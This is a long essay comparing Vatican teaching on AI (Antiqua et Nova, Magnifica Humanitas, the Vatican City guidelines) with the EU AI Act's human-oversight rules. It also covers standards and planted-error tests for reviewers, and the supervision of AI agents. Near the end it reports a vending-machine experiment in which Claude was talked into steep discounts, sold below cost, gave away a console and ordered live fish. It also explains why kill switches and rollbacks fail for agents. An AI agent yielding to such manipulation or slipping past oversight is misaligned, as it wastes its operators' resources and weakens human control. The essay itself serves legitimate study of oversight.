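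Critics suspect that the companies want the association with religious leaders more than their advice. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with US religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that there was "some aspect of PR to it", although he also saw earnest questioning among some company staff. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the effort "at best" a distraction. Countries may also gain in reputation. WAM presents the Emirates as the model for the initiative, and *Why faith leaders must be at the table shaping African values*, a supportive opinion article in Kenya's *The Standard*, notes that Kenya increasingly wants to convene international discussions on governing AI.

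Shields replies that regulation can't keep up with the technology, that most of the people building it want to do it right, and that religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's moral safety. This is difficult to judge because the meetings are private. So far the organisers have published only participants' names and summaries of the topics, which a public relations exercise would also produce. It would be more convincing if a company named something it had changed, or decided not to build, because of what it heard. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, doubts that the meetings leave room for a decision not to build. In Baker's view, they assume that the companies will build these systems and cover only how to make the result good.

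## Two Vatican documents compared with the AI Act, 2025–2026

Catholic leaders have a central authority that most religious communities lack, and since 2024 they have used it to argue that some decisions belong to people. Pope Francis first took the argument to governments on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the G7 leaders at their summit in southern Italy. No pope had addressed the G7 before, according to PBS's *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address G7 summit* (2024). The Vatican's transcript, *The Pope’s G7 Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records him calling AI "an exciting and fearsome tool".

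Francis said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person" and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). Catholic World Report's *Pope Francis at G7* (2024) quotes him also asking for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", and he added that human dignity depends on it. These two demands differ, because if people always decide, the programs make no choices for anyone to control. The employer with 400 applicants could meet the demand for control by having a recruiter watch a queue of outgoing letters, but the demand that people decide seems to require somebody to decide about each applicant.

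Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home, by predicting whether the prisoner will offend again. He feared that the software would in practice make the final decision about a person's future. He also pointed out that people develop and can act in surprising ways, which a prediction from past data can't take into account, however good the data.

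### From moral agency to responsibility

Seven months later, on 28 January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that sets out the reasoning in full. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped that others would read it too.

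The dicasteries begin with the word "intelligence", which they say engineers use functionally, for the ability to perform tasks. In people, they argue, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and a concern for what is true and good. On this view, a tool that ranks applicants better than any recruiter is no closer to being a person. In paragraph 39 they conclude that only the human being is "truly a moral agent", someone who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences", and that only a human can listen to conscience and weigh what good is possible in a given situation. The wording of paragraph 32 is less absolute. It states that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that a later system might.

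In paragraph 44, the dicasteries turn from agency to responsibility. Because "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents", they consider it crucial to be able to identify who is responsible for an AI system. They admit that this is hard, since nobody can easily reconstruct how a large neural network reached its answer, and the results may show only years later. They say that ultimate responsibility should rest with "the human decision-makers", and that there should be accountability for the use of AI at every stage of the process.

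Under paragraph 46, anyone who lets AI do a job and acts on the output remains ultimately responsible for "the power they have delegated". The recruiter who signs 390 rejections unread answers for them, and so does the head of personnel who set up the process. The dicasteries add that responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and that users share it. They also want regulation to keep all legal entities accountable. Spreading responsibility this way gives some protection against the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator absorbs all the blame. But if the employer and the software firm blame each other, the note provides no way to divide responsibility between them.

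The dicasteries also observe, in paragraph 53, that no single person can fully oversee the datasets on which AI systems run, so a user may be responsible for something she could not have checked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control requires at least one person who understands the system and knows that others may hold them responsible. The dicasteries require less understanding, perhaps because they think people are responsible for the act of delegating power itself.

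They also mean more by responsibility than explaining what went wrong. Paragraph 47 describes it as care for others, "which is more than simply accounting for results achieved". An employer who audits its shortlists every quarter and finds no bias has accounted for results. The audits would not easily show whether the employer had cared for an applicant who narrowly missed the shortlist.

None of these paragraphs requires a person to take each decision, and paragraph 46 presupposes that people will delegate. The dicasteries are stricter about particular fields. They write that decisions about a patient's treatment "must always remain with the human person and should never be delegated to AI". They also repeat Francis's warning against letting algorithms judge people from data on their past behaviour, because this leaves no room for mercy or for the hope that someone will change. The general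 argument is therefore for human responsibility, and the dicasteries call for a human decision where they have a more specific concern, such as a patient's vulnerability or a person's capacity to change.

### What the encyclical adds

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it ten days later. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary, explains that the encyclical raised the status of the Church's teaching on AI, because *Antiqua et Nova* came from two Vatican departments while an encyclical carries the full weight of papal social teaching. The Second Vatican Council said that Catholics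 owe such teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", even when the pope does not claim to speak infallibly.

Paragraphs 102 to 106 are the closest to the recruitment example. In them, Leo discusses systems that affect who gets a job, credit or a public service, the possibility of appeal, and what accountability means. Legislators in Brussels and Denver chose to regulate almost the same decisions, which most earlier religious statements did not address. The mention of appeal matters most to the rejected applicant, because it gives her something to ask for. However, it would not ensure that a person reads her application before the rejection goes out, and an appeal helps only people who know that software was involved and have the time and confidence to object.

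In paragraph 109 Leo objects to confining communities to "mere oversight" of standards that others have set elsewhere. His objection applies well to the AI Act. Under Article 14 the software firm decides, at least at first, which of the tool's limitations are relevant and what the recruiter may do about them. European standards bodies are working out the technical detail. By the time the recruiter sees the tool, other people have decided what counts as a good applicant, and she may only watch how the tool applies their criteria. Staff and applicants have had no say in these decisions.

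This rests on the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that a higher authority should not take over what a smaller community can do for itself. In a warehouse, it would mean that workers help decide whether 80 items an hour is a fair target before anyone asks a manager to review the people who missed it. Legislators have hardly tried this. The AI Act requires employers to inform their staff before using a high-risk system on them, but not to consult them. One practical objection is that the firm's engineers know things about the system that the packers don't, but the packers know details of the work, such as how long it takes to reach the top shelf.

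In passages quoted in DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV’s defense of humanity*, Leo also describes "the silent work of millions of people" who keep these systems running through data labelling, model training and content moderation, often with disturbing material. Texts that require human oversight usually treat overseers as a safeguard for other people, though overseers are workers too, and oversight can be a bad job. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to give them "necessary support", but the Act's oversight rules do nothing for the people who labelled the training data.

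Commentators have stressed different parts of the letter. The DT Next article, by a writer who has proposed a United Nations agency for AI, highlights Leo's repeated calls for global regulation and independent oversight. In *Can the Pope’s Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?*, Dobrygowski (2026) welcomes the letter as an endorsement of technology governance, by which he means guardrails on decisions, set by law or by an organisation's own procedures. In *A.I. and the human person*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, the theologian Massaro (2026) finds the letter's judgements on the technology measured. The emphasis on institutions suggests that Leo wants more than a person attentively monitoring a system.

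In paragraphs 197 to 200, which cover weapons, Leo sets criteria for the use of AI in war and demands "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The states that met in Geneva four months later agreed only on "control and human judgment".

The unusual word in the pope's formula is "self-aware", which recalls paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova*, where only a human can be "sufficiently self-aware" to follow conscience. On that reading, Leo wants the commander to understand what she is doing as well as what the weapon can do. The commander who sent a drone after a troop-carrying bus at eight in the morning understood her target. If she had launched it mainly because the software proposed the bus and everyone was in a hurry, she might have had control in the military sense, but hardly in Leo's. An officer could ask herself whether she had Leo's kind of control, but a weapons inspector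 could not test for it.

### The Vatican's own rules

The Church has also written binding rules for Vatican City State, which the pope governs. The state's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), guidelines attached to a decree of 16 December 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. Although called guidelines, they mostly list what officials must and must not do. They apply to the Governorate, which runs the state, and to its scientific bodies, courts, staff and contractors. They do not cover a Catholic school in Lyon, for example, or, apparently, the two dicasteries that wrote *Antiqua et Nova*.

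The strictest rule, Article 12, applies to judges. Courts may use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to research case law and legal scholarship. Decisions on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and whether to adopt any measure are "reserved exclusively for the magistrate", as translated in The Good Newsroom's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place*. The French law of 1978 barred automated profiles from court decisions that assess a person's conduct. The Vatican rule is broader because it covers every measure a judge takes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes a similar principle. According to recital 61, final decision-making in the courts "must remain a human-driven activity".

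Even this rule, which reserves the decision to the judge, can't guarantee that she sees everything relevant. If she asks the software for precedents and receives only four of the six that matter, she will interpret the law herself, but on the basis of a selection she did not make.

Outside the courts, the guidelines bar AI from limiting the judgement of doctors in the state's health service, people responsible for building works, or managers who organise staff. In administrative procedures, AI may only support the official, who keeps the power to decide and remains "l'unica responsabile" (solely responsible) for any measure in which she used AI.

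If the Vatican Museums received 400 applications for a gallery attendant post, Article 11 would let the administration rank them with software. The administration would have to use the software transparently, prevent discrimination and any violation of the applicants' dignity, and ensure that the software did not restrict managers' freedom to choose. Secular employers already claim to do much the same. The article does not require anyone to read the lowest-ranked applications.

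The weak point of the Vatican's law is the phrase "the only one responsible". It prevents an official from blaming the computer, which was presumably the aim, but it also seems to excuse the supplier of a faulty system and the superior who allowed the official ten minutes per case. *Antiqua et Nova* assigns responsibility to everyone from the developer to the user, so on this point the Vatican's law is harsher on the individual than its teaching is, and closer to Elish's crumple zone.

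The decree contains no penalty clause, though staff who ignored it could presumably face ordinary discipline. It required implementing laws and regulations within twelve months, to be drafted by a commission of five officials. Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence* records that they come from the legal office, the telecommunications and information systems department and the security services. The commission also gives opinions on proposed uses of AI and reports on their impact every six months. It has no seat for a doctor, a museum attendant or a patient, which is odd given what Leo later wrote about communities and standards.

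*La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* (Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames, 2025), a Spanish study, praises the decree for its moral coherence and for taking effect 15 days after signature, while the EU's Act is being phased in over several years. This comparison is too favourable to the Vatican, because the decree left the details to later laws and covers a single small administration. According to the study, the decree also drew explicitly on *Antiqua et Nova*, but that document appeared six weeks after the decree. The decree's preamble cites *Laudato Si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment.

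Their account of why the two systems differ is more persuasive. The EU protects fundamental rights through secular law and within a common market, so it accepts proportionate exceptions. The Vatican starts from the belief that people are made in the image of God and that their dignity is sacred.

### Side by side with Article 14

The table compares the AI Act's article on human oversight, and the related duties in Article 26, with Leo's encyclical. The right-hand column also draws on *Antiqua et Nova*, because the encyclical builds on it.

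| | AI Act, Article 14 | *Magnifica Humanitas*, read with *Antiqua et Nova* |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those made with listed high-risk systems, including recruitment and credit scoring; military systems fall outside the Act | Jobs, credit and public services; the use of weapons; in *Antiqua et Nova*, also medical treatment |
| Who must act | The provider, by design; the deployer, by appointing overseers | Everyone from developer to user; states, through regulation; communities, in setting standards |
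| What the person must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the output, stop the system | Judge by conscience; over weapons, exercise "effective, self-aware and responsible" control |
| Why | To prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Because of human dignity, and because only people can be responsible |
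| Who answers | The two companies | The people who decide, delegate or design, and the organisations they work for |
| Sanction | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | None in civil law; conscience and, in principle, church discipline |

The AI Act and the Vatican documents agree most about the overseer's state of mind. Article 14 calls for the overseer to remain aware that she may trust the system too much, and the dicasteries warn users against becoming "overly dependent" on AI for their decisions. The texts differ on her personal responsibility. The AI Act places no duty on the recruiter herself, so if she approves all 390 rejections unread, possibly nobody has breached it. Under Vatican teaching she is clearly at fault, because she had the power to decide about other people and did not use it properly.

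The recruiter would not always be to blame. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, lists ignorance, inadvertence, duress, fear and habit among the things that can reduce or remove a person's responsibility for an act. Automation bias is much like a habit. A recruiter with one afternoon for 400 files and a manager who resents overrides would have a good excuse, and more of the responsibility would then lie with the manager. The Act would also apply to the employer, through its requirement of support, but the test would be what the employer had provided, not how freely the recruiter had acted.

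Canon law, the Church's internal legal system, can penalise a Catholic who obstinately rejects papal teaching after a warning. This rule concerns the views a person holds, and it is hard to imagine a bishop applying it to an employer's choice of software. The encyclical has more practical force in the hospitals, schools and charities that the Church runs in most countries, where managers may have to explain to a bishop, or to their own staff, why an unexplained score decided who got a job.

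### What reviewers' mistakes do to each argument

Article 14 requires human oversight to reduce risk, so evidence that overseers miss errors counts directly against the requirement. The legislature could move the recruiter to audits, or replace her with a second piece of software, without giving up that aim.

The Vatican's case for human oversight rests on the view that responsibility can't pass to a machine. If so, it stays with people however badly they perform, much as parents remain responsible for a child they are raising poorly. The case therefore doesn't depend on the human overseer catching errors. No experiment could show that a ranking tool has a conscience, and someone who holds this view can accept every result about automation bias and still want a human to decide.

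The evidence still affects the Church's argument. An employer who relies on that argument needs overseers who make their own judgments, because an overseer who simply defers to the score exercises no conscience.

The evidence also changes what a responsible person ought to do. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of intelligence *Antiqua et Nova* relies on, counted docility, the readiness to learn from others, as a part of prudence. He also held that ignorance is no excuse when a person could and should have known better. A recruiter who learns that she favours applicants from her own country, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did, cannot in good conscience keep trusting her first impression. She may have to hide the nationality field or give the software's advice more weight. An employer who has read that reviewers miss most errors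 is likewise responsible for changing nothing.

This has a drawback that defenders of the religious view should admit. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 good applicants and the conscientious recruiter wrongly rejects 30, relying on the recruiter gives every applicant a human judgement but leaves ten more good applicants without a job. The dicasteries write that human dignity must never be violated for the sake of efficiency, but in this example the tool's advantage is a matter of justice as well as efficiency, because ten more people are treated as they deserve.

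### Must a person judge every case?

The argument from moral agency is that only a being that chooses freely and accepts the consequences can be morally responsible. Machines don't do this, so a machine can't be responsible for a rejection, and therefore some person must be. This last step assumes that someone is always responsible, a premise the dicasteries hardly defend.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article on the "responsibility gap" that when a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator can no longer predict what it will do, and that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they could not foresee or control. On his account, declaring that human decision-makers are responsible doesn't make them so. The dicasteries partly concede the problem when they describe how opaque these systems are. Their best reply is in paragraph 46, which locates responsibility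 in the decision to delegate. The employer may not have foreseen that the tool would mark down a particular applicant, but it knew it was letting a tool it didn't understand reject people.

Robert Sparrow drew a different conclusion in his article "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that armies should not use an autonomous weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. This comes close to Francis's call for a ban. Applying the same principle to recruitment would be drastic, since it would forbid any tool whose mistakes nobody could answer for, even if a recruiter oversaw it.

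In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a system without a mind can still be a moral agent, in the limited sense that it is a source of good or harm, and that people can hold it accountable by correcting or disconnecting it. They agreed that this is not responsibility in the full sense, so much of the disagreement with the Vatican is about the word "agent". Their proposal does show how much a society can do about a harmful system without first finding a guilty person. The law does something similar when it makes a dog's owner pay for harm the dog has done.

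Even if someone must always be responsible, it doesn't follow that a person has to judge each case. The head of personnel can be responsible for all 390 rejections because she chose the tool, tested it, set its criteria and kept the power to stop it. In the same way, a minister who sets an income limit for a benefit is responsible for excluding every family just above it, although she has met none of them.

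Catholic theology has long accepted that general rules can be better than case-by-case human judgment. Aquinas asked whether it would be better to leave everything to judges than to make laws, and he decided for laws. He thought it was easier to find a few wise legislators than the many wise judges one would need. He also argued that legislators have time to deliberate and decide about the future in general terms, while a judge has particular people in front of him and may be moved by love, hatred or greed. A manager could use this argument to defend automated shortlisting, given how the human professionals behaved in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

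But Aquinas also thought that no law can foresee every case, so some matters have to be left to judges, and that it is sometimes right to depart from the letter of a law to do justice. An applicant whose CV has a five-year gap because she was nursing her father is such a case. This supports giving applicants a way to reach a person who can set the result aside when a case doesn't fit, roughly as an appeal does, but it doesn't support a fresh judgement on all 400.

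One reason not to treat the ranking tool like a law comes from Aquinas, who held that a law must be made known to the people it binds. The applicant in eleventh place does not know the rule that placed her there, and with many systems the employer doesn't either. If neither can state the rule, nobody has made a general decision they could answer for as the minister does. An employer that wants to be responsible only for the system would therefore need to be able to state and defend the system's criteria.

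A duty to judge each case requires another premise, about what it is to judge a person. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser supplied one for weapons in 2015. They imagined a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but who kills only lawful targets. Most people think something is wrong with his killings, although the outcomes are the same as a decent soldier's. They concluded that it matters whether someone kills for the right reasons, and that a machine can't meet that standard because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

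*Antiqua et Nova* could support a similar premise about applicants and patients. Paragraph 61 describes empathy as the ability to listen and to recognise "another's irreducible uniqueness", which the dicasteries believe no AI can do. If judging a person properly includes recognising them in this way, no score, however accurate, is a proper judgement of them. But the dicasteries make this point about relationships and don't extend it to hiring. An employer could reasonably reply that a job application is not that kind of relationship, and that human recruiters who have read many files don't show much empathy either.

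In his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision," the legal scholar Aziz Huq found that the reasons people give for such a right did not support a general one. He suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. His argument is strong where a person mainly wants the right result, as with a tax refund, but weaker in Francis's example of a prisoner who hopes to go home. The prisoner wants an accurate prediction, but he may also want to tell someone that he has changed and have that person decide whether to believe him.

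In a 2022 article on "tragic choices", John Danaher argued that some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, leave a moral burden whichever way they go, and that handing a few of them to machines could spare people that burden. He acknowledged that this has drawbacks, but thought the benefits might outweigh them in some cases.

The dicasteries' rule on medical treatment excludes letting software decide which patient gets a hospital bed. Their concept of responsibility as care offers a reason. A doctor who made the choice can tell the family of the patient who did not get the bed that she decided and why, and stay while they are angry with her. If software had decided, somebody could still explain the criteria to the family, but nobody could truthfully claim to have made the decision.

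## Standards, guidance and tests for effective oversight, 2024–2026

An organisation that keeps a person in charge of its software, for safety or for reasons of conscience, needs to know what that person must be able to do and how to check that she does it. The EU's AI Act was due to require human oversight of recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

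The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 14 is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text, so software firms know what they will have to design for, but no authority can yet fine them for not complying with it.

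Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly or if public authorities are to use it. A ranking tool that a firm sells to private employers in 2026 and never alters might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

### The missing standard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to "properly understand" a system, but the Act leaves much of what that involves in practice to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the standards on high-risk systems. If the standards process fails, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications" instead.

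Most members of the committee that writes the standards come from industry. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, because they lack the money or don't know that they can. The oversight standard may follow the pattern of the work on accuracy, which sets out metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy a system must reach before it can be sold. If so, an employer will learn how to measure its recruiter's oversight but not what result is good enough.

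Article 96 of the Act also obliges the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover an earlier step, deciding whether a system is high-risk.

### A review rule already in force

Human review already has a legal effect under Article 50(4) of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

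Suppose a local news site has software write up the town council's budget meeting. If the editor checks the figures against the council's papers, corrects one and publishes the story under the site's name, the story needs no label saying that software wrote it. If she reads only the headline before clicking "publish", the site still holds editorial responsibility, but it is hard to call this a review. The article does not specify how thorough the review must be. The Working Party's test for data protection would be a sensible guide. It requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the result and has considered the relevant information.

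The Commission's first draft of a voluntary code on labelling, published in December 2025, called for publishers who rely on the exemption to document the review and identify who holds editorial responsibility. This record proves that someone approved the text, but not that they checked the figures. An inspector might learn more from the corrections, since an editor who approves 600 AI-written articles in a month without changing a single number is either using very accurate software or not reading the articles.

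The rule usefully requires someone to check the text and someone to answer for it, which Article 14 does not. But it gives publishers a reason to claim a review that hardly took place, since readers may distrust a labelled article. Article 22 of the GDPR creates the same temptation because its duties no longer apply once a human takes part. A publisher that wrongly omits the label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

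### Spain's interim advice

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency, wrote its oversight guideline with companies and experts in a pilot scheme for testing AI under official supervision. The guideline is not binding, and the agency intends to update it as the standards develop. The guideline's two worked examples are a system that proposes how much financial aid a family should receive and a smart insulin pump.

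For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act and correcting it afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This is stricter than the Act, but reviewers tend to rubber-stamp when they must validate every action. In the insulin example, a doctor validates or adjusts every dose the system proposes. Some pumps now adjust the dose every few minutes, so a doctor with 100 patients could not review each change and would end up approving them unread. Under the test in the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper, the process would then be automated in effect.

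The guideline's advice on records is better. It recommends that the system log both its proposal and the person's final action. Anyone can then calculate how often an official departs from the software's proposals, and in which direction.

AESIA also wants systems to explain a refusal by describing what would have changed the result, much as the EU Court of Justice suggested for credit scoring in February 2025. It wants organisations to test overseers after their training.

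Its most original measure is a "forced error" mode, a setting the software firm builds in to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. The organisation using the system runs the exercise before launch and as training, then analyses the answers. The agency restricts the mode to test environments because a false output in real use could lead to a real mistake. That concern is reasonable, but people who know they are being tested look for errors more carefully than they do in routine work.

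### What an overseer needs

Before testing an overseer, an organisation should make sure that she is able to pass. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The table applies them to the recruiter with 400 applications.

| Condition | She meets it if | She fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can hold back or change a rejection before it goes out | The letters go out at noon whether or not she has finished |
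| Access to information | She can open the files and knows what the score measures | She sees only names and scores |
| Self-control | She is alert enough to act on her own judgement | She has been reading for nine hours and clicks out of habit |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch wrongful rejections | She wants to clear the queue because her bonus depends on it |

The AI Act covers the overseer's power and information fairly well, through the five abilities in Article 14 and the employer's duty to give overseers authority and support. It touches on self-control by mentioning automation bias, but it does not mention the overseer's intentions, perhaps because a law can hardly prescribe motives. However, an inspector could easily check a bonus scheme, and one that pays by the number of files closed makes careful review less likely.

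Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) expand on these conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The 20 researchers, mostly from computer science, psychology and law, developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects and overrides wrong outputs. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Since combinations of people and AI usually perform worse than the better of the two alone, a regulator would be unwise to make the highest level a general requirement.

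The framework is most useful for finding out why an overseer let an error through. Suppose the software overlooks an applicant's forklift licence and the recruiter lets the rejection stand. This may be a failure of monitoring. If she could not see the original CV on her screen, she needs better access. If the licence was on page four, she needs a better display. If she saw the licence but did not realise that the job required it, she needs better training. Alternatively, she may have noticed the mistake but lacked permission to change the score, or correcting it may have taken an hour on the phone to the software firm. More training would not help in either case.

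Gaube and colleagues also argue that effective oversight often needs several layers. The recruiter corrects individual cases, an analyst compares shortlists over months and can have the model retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the legal and contractual duties. A recruiter who suspects that the tool marks down applicants from one college can't prove it from a single vacancy, but she can report it to the analyst.

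The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's two-person check on face recognition could have the same weakness. The exercise showed that the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but it did not measure whether organisations using it catch more errors.

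Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch also matters for testing. A recruiter whose sign-off is required (a gate) is easy to identify, but her sign-offs are not evidence of good judgement. A recruiter who can only correct the system (a switch) is harder to assess. If she watches a sound output and rightly does nothing, the result is the same as if she had been asleep, although, as Baum and Laux point out, she would have stopped a faulty one. Testers therefore can't tell from the records of a smoothly running system whether its overseer was vigilant or absent.

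They also describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has adopted its criteria for a dangerous case. She can override it, but she is likely to overlook the same patients it misses. They suggest comparing such a person's judgement with an independent benchmark. Any test of her should therefore include the kinds of case the system tends to get wrong.

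### Planting errors

The direct way to test whether overseers would stop faulty outputs is to show them some. Airports test luggage screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and, after the screener responds, tells her that the object was not real. The same approach could work in recruitment without risking the mistakes that AESIA fears. The employer would add fictional applicants whose files the software has misread, for example by dropping a qualification, and would remove them before making offers.

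Suppose the employer plants 100 wrong outputs among 2,000 cases and the recruiter catches 62. Her true rate could be higher or lower, because another 100 errors might be easier or harder to catch. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 71 per cent. A recruiter whose true rate was 52 per cent would catch 62 or more by luck about three times in a hundred, and one whose true rate was 71 per cent would catch 62 or fewer about as often. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted errors. If she caught 248 of 400, the interval would be roughly 57 to 67 per cent.

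At five minutes a file, 2,000 cases take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A separate examination of that length is unrealistic, and a short one would not reproduce the boredom of the real job. If the employer mixes the 100 planted files into her normal work, the test adds only a little over eight hours. She should know that the employer plants files, but not which ones.

The proportion of planted errors also matters. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A recruiter who meets a planted error in every twentieth file may therefore stay more alert than she would with a tool that errs once in a hundred files. In that case, the 62 per cent figure is probably too high.

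The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A misread certificate is easy to plant, but a slight, consistent preference for younger applicants is not visible in any single file, so the analyst still has to look for it.

### Where the pass mark comes from

Baum and Laux are right that nobody can look up what is safe enough. But the purpose of review does set two limits.

At a minimum, the overseer must remove more errors than she adds at the tool's error rate in real use. Suppose that in the test she also overturned 19 of the 1,900 correct outputs, or 1 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she meets this standard with a tool that errs in one case in 20 but not with one that errs in one case in 100.

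The other limit is the number of wrong results that the people affected should have to accept. Suppose a regulator sets it at 40 in 2,000, and the tool alone produces 100. A recruiter who never changes a correct result to a wrong one then has to catch at least 60 per cent of the errors. Her score of 62 out of 100 looks sufficient, but her true rate may be only 52 per cent, which would leave 48 errors. The regulator would have to require a score of about 70 to be reasonably confident that she catches 60 per cent. If she also makes 19 correct results wrong, she has to catch 79 errors to stay within the limit, before any allowance for chance.

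A single pass mark for all overseers, such as 80 per cent, would be simple to write into a standard but hard to defend, because it would be needlessly strict for a tool that rarely errs and too lenient for one that often does. A defensible rule would limit the number of wrong results that may remain after review, and base each overseer's pass mark on that limit and the tool's error rate.

Engineers can't determine that number by measurement, because it depends on how bad a wrongful rejection is compared with a wasted interview. The software firm and the employer save money if the limit is high, so they shouldn't choose it. Under the Act, however, most providers assess their own compliance before selling a system, and outside assessment is required only in limited cases. The standards committee would be well suited to settle the method, including how many errors to plant and how to report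 the uncertainty. The legislature or a public authority should set the limit after hearing from applicants, staff and employers, and it should differ between hiring, credit and medicine. National authorities will need staff for this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Germany's draft law planned 100 full-time posts for its national body.

If a recruiter scores low, the employer should give her more time or a better display and repeat the test before considering discipline. If she still misses too many errors, the employer has to stop counting her as a safeguard and decide whether the tool is acceptable without one. Publishing individual scores would probably make reviewers work faster and more defensively, and give the employer a named person to blame.

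### Agents that act too often to check

AI agents may not produce a list of outputs that a person can review. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who prompted it. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

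A supervisor could have stopped the console, but a slightly generous discount would hardly have alarmed anyone. Checking every message soon becomes impossible. An agent that handles 40 messages an hour around the clock handles 960 a day, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 16 hours.

Reading a random sample helps a supervisor find frequent mistakes. If 2 per cent of the agent's actions are wrong, a daily sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one mistake, and after a week the supervisor is almost certain to have seen some. But if the agent does one disastrous thing in a day, such as sending an applicant's medical history to the wrong company, the sample has only about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and the supervisor would see it only after the message had been sent.

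Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the usual emergency tools also work badly for AI agents. Someone must specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill switch, but an agent in a new situation may do something nobody listed. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't exist once a message has been sent. They think Article 14 rests on naive assumptions that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is feasible. They add that the firm selling an agent often builds it on another company's model and receives too little information about that model to help overseers understand it. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

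Their criticism of the law is partly too harsh. Under Article 14, a person can press the stop button because something looks odd, without a list of triggers. That person still has to notice in time, which supports the critics' wider point. The article also requires oversight measures that match the system's "level of autonomy". An authority could read this as requiring providers to limit what an agent may do wherever nobody can keep up with it.

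They also claim that the Act does not oblige organisations using a system to carry out the oversight measures the provider specified. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that Article 26 requires those organisations to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. This reading seems better. Article 26 also leaves an organisation free to arrange its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures, and there would be little reason to grant this freedom if implementing them were optional.

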